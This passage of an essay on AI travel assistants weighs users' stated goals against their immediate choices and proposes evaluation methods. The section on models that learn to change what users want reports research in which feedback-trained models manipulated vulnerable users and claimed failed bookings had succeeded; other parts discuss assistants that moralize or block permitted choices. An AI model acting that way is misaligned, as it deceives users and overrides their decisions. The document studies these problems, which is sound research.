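A developer would need separate measurements of each layer over months, plus data on similar users with a less active assistant. Nobody has run this experiment, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to define the layers, where to set the caps and which baseline to use. The idea is better as a list of things to monitor than as a training objective. Their least controversial limit is that an assistant shouldn't make a user's factual beliefs less accurate, and developers could adopt it without the others.

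### Standing permissions

The developer could also let users decide when the assistant should hold them to a goal. A user might write, "Until December, take the train if it costs up to €100 more and takes up to six hours longer, unless someone is waiting for me. If I ask to fly anyway, make me wait a day." The assistant then has to guess much less about what the user wants, because the user has given limits on cost and time, an exception, an end date and a means of enforcement.

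People already write to AI systems this way. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents often distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, using phrases like "unless otherwise asked". Simple comparisons between answers don't capture such conditions. Both developers' rules also allow them, since users can adjust many of the models' defaults.

Training is still necessary, because assistants normally let a user's latest instruction replace an earlier one, which would make the permission useless. The training data should include examples in which the model keeps to the restriction, others in which the user lifts it properly or has an emergency, and many in which the user has stated a goal but granted no permission. Without that last group, the model may learn to treat every remark about flying less as an order to block flights.

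Permissions fail when people don't set them or set them badly, as happened with the Philippine savings accounts. Some people would object to the assistant remembering anything. About 1% of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents said they didn't want a model to adapt to them. If a user hasn't set a suitable permission, the assistant has to decide whether to guess or ask.

### When to ask

Let $p$ be the chance that the user would side with the commitment if the assistant asked. Suppose the loss to the user is 6 if the assistant wrongly follows the booking, 10 if it wrongly holds them to the commitment, and 1 if it asks, which reveals the answer. These numbers are illustrative, but it is reasonable to treat overriding the user as the worse mistake. The expected losses are $6p$ for following the booking, $10(1-p)$ for holding to the commitment, and 1 for asking.

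| Chance of siding with the commitment | Follow the choice | Hold to the commitment | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 9 | 1 | Follow the choice |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 6 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 1 | Hold to the commitment |

Asking is best whenever $p$ is between about 0.17 and 0.9, so the assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of $p$. It should ask even when it thinks the user will probably stick with the flight.

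The range of $p$ in which asking is worthwhile depends on the circumstances. If one answer would cover ten similar trips, following the choice at $p = 0.1$ would lose an expected 6 units over the ten, so asking once is worthwhile after all. If the user is asleep and waiting would lose 4 units because the fare is about to rise, the assistant should never ask. It should follow the choice unless $p$ is above 0.625, the point at which the two kinds of mistake have the same expected loss.

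The rule also assumes that the answer is reliable. If a leading question or a bad mood makes it wrong one time in five, asking at $p = 0.4$ costs

$$1 + 0.2 \times (2.4 + 6) = 2.68,$$

which is slightly worse than just booking the flight.

For real trips, asking is usually much better than guessing. In the earlier example, a user who had lapsed would gain €10 from taking the train, and one with little concern for carbon would lose €60. If answering a question takes three minutes, worth €0.50 to the user, the assistant should ask unless $p$ is below 5% or above 99%. It should never ask about a 24-cent carbon offset, because the user's time is worth more than the offset.

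To learn this rule, a model needs estimates of $p$ that match how often users side with their commitments. A developer can check these by having the assistant ask a random sample of users. Comparing single replies won't teach the rule, because a rater who sees only the next message may well prefer a booked ticket to a question. Raters would have to judge the whole exchange, including what the user's answer prevented. Estimates of the losses also need to come from users where possible. The loss from being asked is larger for someone who hates interruptions, and the loss from being held to a goal is smaller for someone who asked for help with it.

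### Models that learn to change what users want

Several of these methods reward an assistant when the user approves later. The assistant can then score well either by serving the user's preferences or by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

A user might feel guilty about flying and rate every flight 6 out of 10, and also rate every train journey 6 because it is tiring. Over ten trips, any mix of the two earns 60 points if the assistant doesn't influence the ratings. But if the assistant keeps remarking that one passenger makes no difference, the guilt might disappear after three trips and the user might rate each of the remaining seven flights 9, for a total of $3 \times 6 + 7 \times 9 = 81$. An assistant could earn just as much by sending articles about melting glaciers until the user loved trains. Training a model to maximise total approval therefore encourages it to learn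 one of these strategies, even though nobody asked it to change the user's mind.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead treat preferences as something the AI's actions can change, and show that standard training can then reward a system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. As *Constructive Alignment* summarises their results, each method also favours the preferences a person has at a particular time. Learning from demonstrations favours early preferences, human feedback favours those held after the interaction, and a recommender system favours whatever engages the person now.

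Training the assistant to optimize only for the current trip would remove the reward for the slow campaign but not the incentive to flatter. It would also make the assistant worse at anything that takes months, including helping someone cut their emissions. A stricter rule would allow an action only if it does at least as well as inaction under every preference the user might come to have. Inaction always passes that test, so an assistant that followed the rule might rarely act. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the goal and found that every one either allowed unwanted influence or was too cautious.

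*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) later found the problem in language models trained on ratings from simulated users. In a booking task, models learned to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Extra safety training and a second model that screened the training data helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Real people might be harder to fool than simulated users, or might reward manipulation less consistently. Even so, a developer who looked only at average ratings wouldn't notice a problem confined to 2% of users.

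A developer can reduce the incentive by scoring each trip against both the goals the user recorded before the assistant started advising them and their goals afterwards. The assistant would then gain little from the campaign against guilt, because in January the user wanted to fly less. But this scoring would also penalize an assistant that accurately told the user how little carbon the train saves, if that led them to drop the goal. To avoid this, the developer could also ask users in January which kinds of influence they accept. Many would probably agree to see figures and get one reminder, but few would agree to a stream of articles picked to change their mind.

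## How a model's handling could be evaluated

To test how an assistant handles these conflicts, a developer needs a right answer for each case, but the obvious ways of choosing one favour one side of the question. Scoring a model by what the user goes on to choose, as in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, favours following users' choices, and scoring it by the goal the user stated favours holding them to that goal.

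Asking people to judge the replies doesn't avoid the problem, because their verdict depends on what they have in mind. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, had 198 people compare an ordinary model's replies with those of a version trained to leave more of the judgement to the user, given the same prompts. People who picked the reply they preferred chose the retrained version's 46% of the time. People asked to pick as if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves chose it 53% of the time. That shift is small, given that the instruction came close to describing the retrained version, but it changed which model's replies people chose more often.

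### Tests that come close

The closest existing test is GoalPref-Bench, from Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026). In each of its 250 scenarios, written by GPT-4o, a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but also to do extreme workouts. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B played an adviser, and another played a user who rejected any advice that took effort. In each of ten rounds, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the adviser had given in to the preference. The odds that the adviser had given in rose by about 40% with each round.

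Kelley and Riedl also tested personalization. Giving the adviser a profile of the user, with details such as age, job and personality, made no clear difference, but the adviser gave in significantly more often when the user's objections drew on their own life. On other tasks, which covered nine models, profiles made models more likely to challenge how people framed a request for advice, but more open to the other side in a debate.

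The GoalPref-Bench scripts are written so that the goal should win. The simulated user "genuinely" wants it, starts out unaware of key facts and objects only because reaching it is hard. The adviser is also told to help the user reach the goal. A model that never gave in would get a perfect score, even if it would also keep arguing for the train after a user had explained about dinner with their mother. So the benchmark can test whether a model persists when a user keeps objecting, but not whether it recognises a good reason to stop.

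An assistant can also go wrong earlier, by misreading why a user made a series of choices. If a user has always picked morning trains over evening flights, they may care about emissions or about arriving early. Asking the assistant to predict whether they would pick an evening train or a morning flight would show which it had inferred. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a test like this. Its prompts described between 5 and 40 choices in which a value, such as not harming others, always came with a superficial feature, such as formal language. The model then predicted what the same user would choose when one option had the value and the other had the feature.

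Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and each did so less than half the time. Giving them more examples made almost no difference. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The newest of these models dates from April 2025, so current ones may do better. The score a model ought to get is also unclear, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and some people may care most about formal language. In a separate check, people matched a value to the right option 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so nobody knows how people would do at the models' task. These caveats do less to explain why the models scored low even with explicit instructions. That result suggests that an assistant could learn a user's favourite departure time from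 their bookings and miss the reason they took the train.

In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) evaluate models without setting a right answer. They wrote 541 cases in which an assistant's notes about a user conflict and nothing in the notes resolves the conflict. For example, the user may have taken up and dropped the same habit several times. Two AI judges scored replies from five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on whether the replies noticed the conflict, explained it, avoided overconfidence, asked a useful question and stuck to the notes.

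Even the best model scored below 15 out of 20. Models did worst when the user's behaviour kept swinging back and forth. They recounted the history accurately, scoring about 3.5 out of 4, but scored only about 0.7 for asking the question that mattered. Fixed rules, such as going by the latest behaviour or always asking, also fell short. The scoring rewards good questions but deducts nothing for the user's time, so it can't show when a model asks too many questions.

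Two narrower tests involve stored preferences. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) sets a user's usual writing preferences against a new request to rework a text, and *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models decide whether to ignore past preferences, partly keep them or let them dominate. An assistant with an old note about emissions has the same three options. But users give up very little by keeping to a writing style, so these tests leave out the temptation and sacrifice that make choosing the train difficult.

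### Models' own trade-offs

Several other tests measure which values a model favours when it makes the choice itself. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) had models choose what to do in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike when a friend cooked it. It also found that written instructions did little to change GPT-4-turbo's priorities. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LitmusValues, which ranks 16 values by how often a model chooses each one over the others. For both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, privacy ranked 14th in their stated values but first in their choices.

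A similar project, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025), is based on a psychological model of polite speech. It estimates how much weight a language model gives to being informative, being kind and managing how it comes across, for instance when a friend asks for an opinion on an awful cake.

None of these tests includes a user whose choice conflicts with their own goal. A model that ranks sustainability far above money could still book the flight, because the trip and the money are the user's, and one that ranks money first could still nag its user about a promise to take the train.

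### Scenarios with a known cause

A fuller test could begin with cases that people on different sides would judge the same way. Each scenario should include facts that establish which of the six causes produced the conflict, because the right response depends on the cause.

Suppose a developer writes 200 scenarios. In 100 of them, the user makes a considered refusal to take the train. They know what the train costs and how much carbon it saves, and they say while booking that their mother is expecting them. They made the same choice on a calm day last month and were glad afterwards. In these scenarios, the assistant should book the flight.

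In the other 100 cases, the user is having a lapse they had asked the assistant to help with. In January, knowing the same figures, they told the assistant to book the train within set limits and to make them wait a day if they asked to fly. They have regretted every flight they have taken since. At midnight they write, "Just book the flight." The assistant should still make them wait a day.

Defenders of abstract commitments have little reason to object to the flight in the first group, because the user weighed the goal and put something else first. Sugden would normally let people act on impulse, but he accepts that some people want outside constraints. The developer could show the drafts to readers who hold each view and drop any scenario they disagree about.

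The scenarios should come in pairs with the same train, surcharge and final message, so that only the user's history differs. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when AI agents should check with a user before acting, shows that a method can score well overall while ignoring differences that matter. The two scenarios in each of its 48 matched pairs differ in one important feature, such as whether an agent moves a file to the bin, where the user can restore it, or deletes it permanently. A simple keyword rule agreed with human annotators more often than eight of ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

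For the same reason, some of the considered refusals should include a flight ban that the user has properly lifted, or a train that exceeds the limits they set. Otherwise a model could get all 200 right just by checking whether the record contains a ban.

The model should also do the booking on a simulated travel site, instead of only saying what it would do. Every model in *DelegationBench* stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task than when it judged a proposed action. The developer should run each scenario twice, once with the full record and once through the assistant's own memory. The four memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested kept all the information needed to see the conflict in 46% to 92% of cases. If a model fails only when it relies on memory, the developer should start by fixing the memory.

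### Two error rates and the cost of asking

A model that always follows the user's choice gets every considered refusal right and every lapse wrong, and one that always holds to the commitment does the reverse. Both score 50%, the same as chance, so the developer should report the error rates for refusals and lapses separately. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does this for AI agents that exceed their authority. It reports both how many unauthorised actions a system blocks and how many required actions it completes, because a system could stop more unauthorised actions by blocking everything. It also measures how often the system interrupts the user and how much of their time this takes.

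A test that counted only how often a model gave up correct answers under pressure would reward it for never changing its mind. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, GPT-4o gave up 6% of its correct answers under strong pressure of this kind, but it also corrected 21% of its wrong ones.

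Under pressure on moral questions, the nine models gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rate, about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on these questions. But the models' moral answers had matched the benchmark only half the time before any pressure, so they may have had no basis for judging it.

For the 200 travel scenarios, the table uses the illustrative losses from the rule for when to ask: 10 for wrongly overriding the user, 6 for wrongly following the booking and 1 for each question.

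| Model | Refusals overridden (of 100) | Lapses indulged (of 100) | Questions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the choice | 0 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| Always holds to the commitment | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always asks which ticket to book | 0 | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| Model A | 5 | 15 | 0 | 140 |
| Model B | 15 | 5 | 0 | 180 |

Always asking does worse than always following the choice. A tempted user who is asked at midnight will choose the flight, which the day's wait was supposed to prevent, so asking takes time without preventing any mistakes.

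Models A and B are both right 90% of the time. A scores better with these losses, but B would score better if indulging a lapse were worse than overriding a refusal. Publishing the counts lets readers apply their own losses. Small differences between models would mean little, because with 100 scenarios in each half, an observed error rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%.

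The record settles all 200 of these cases, so a model could get a perfect score without ever asking the user. The developer would need perhaps 100 more cases in which the cause is unclear. For those, evaluators would ignore which ticket the model bought and score whether it asked, whether the answer could have changed the booking, and how long the user took to reply. In a few of these cases, asking should be a mistake, for example because the user is asleep and the fare is about to rise.

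### Raising the cost

The developer could also raise the train's surcharge step by step and see where the model switches to the flight. Suppose it books for two users who value an hour at €10. One has said they would pay €300 to avoid a tonne of CO2, and the other €700. The train's five extra hours cost each of them €50, and the 0.2 tonnes it saves are worth €60 to the first user and €140 to the second. A model that uses their figures should switch to the flight once the surcharge passes €10 for the first user and €90 for the second. If it switches at €60 for both, it is applying its own carbon price of €550 a tonne. Each surcharge needs a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

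*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly used models' choices in four areas of medical diagnosis to infer how much weight each model gave to avoiding different outcomes. Many models were fairly coherent, but they had significant weaknesses in adopting the preferences a user specified. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model will apply a trade-off just because the user has stated it.

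If the user has said only that they want to cut their emissions, the switching point shows how much extra the model would spend to do so, but not whether that amount is right. The check can still expose extremes. A model that never switches to flying would pay €374 extra for the train from Barcelona to London, and one that switches when the train costs €1 more and is just as fast is ignoring the goal.

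### Reversing the order

A model may go by whichever of two conflicting notes it read last. To test this, the developer can swap the order of the notes without changing their dates. Nothing about the user has changed, so the booking shouldn't change either. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the developer should compare how often the booking changes after a swap with how often it changes when the text stays the same.

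Reversing the events themselves is harder to interpret. If the user turns down a train in January and announces the goal in June, they may have adopted the goal because they regretted the flight, and a different response may be right. For a fair check, the scenario has to rule out a change of mind. It could include, for instance, a confirmation from the user last week that they still want to cut their emissions and still fly when their mother is expecting them.

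### Swapping the goal

To test for moralizing, the developer could replace "I want to cut my travel emissions" with "I want to ride as many of Europe's railway lines as I can" and keep the train, the €80, the five hours and the user's refusal the same. If the model reminds the climate-minded user of their goal more often than the rail enthusiast, or stops suggesting the train to them only at a higher surcharge, it may be enforcing the climate goal because it approves of that goal.

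*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a related test. Simulated users hold an odd value, such as caring about palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. Models score poorly if they steer the user towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models gave users' agency the most support across the benchmark's six behaviours, but the least on this one. The test can detect models that dismiss odd goals, but not models that push admired goals too hard, because it includes no admired goals for comparison.

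A model may be justified in treating the climate-minded user somewhat differently from the railway enthusiast, because emissions harm other people and missing a railway line doesn't. A cleaner comparison would use two goals that affect only the user, such as learning Italian and climbing a video game's rankings, with the same fee and hours for each.

Evaluators should check the model's wording as well as the booking it makes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes some in which the AI passed moral judgment on people's spending, dating and gaming and told them what they "should" and "must" do. A model that lectured the language learner and the gamer equally would pass the swap test, so the developer also needs to count the unrequested reminders each user gets.

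### Asking users weeks later

Scripted users can't regret a trip, so the developer should eventually ask real users whether they regret theirs. Their immediate reactions aren't enough, because in the conversations that *Who's in Charge?* describes, people often accepted the AI's verdict with replies like "you're right" and "I'll do it" without working out what they thought themselves.

Following people for longer is feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal advice with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and others had no AI.

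Researchers could randomly assign consenting travelers to an assistant that follows their choices, one that holds them to their goal within limits they have agreed to, or one that asks which to follow. A few weeks after each trip, they would ask whether the traveler endorsed what the assistant did and which assistant they wanted for the next trip. People tend to come to approve of whatever happened to them, so high approval in one group would prove little. A large gap between the randomly assigned groups would be good evidence that one approach suits people better on average, though it wouldn't show whether a particular choice of flight had been a lapse.

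The assistant might also have won approval by changing what people wanted. Researchers should record everyone's goals before the study and check whether those goals changed more in one group than in the others.

Some people won't reply, and they may differ from those who do. If 120 of 200 travellers answer and 90 of them endorse the booking, the approval rate is 75%. Depending on what the other 80 think, the rate among all 200 could be from 45% to 85%.
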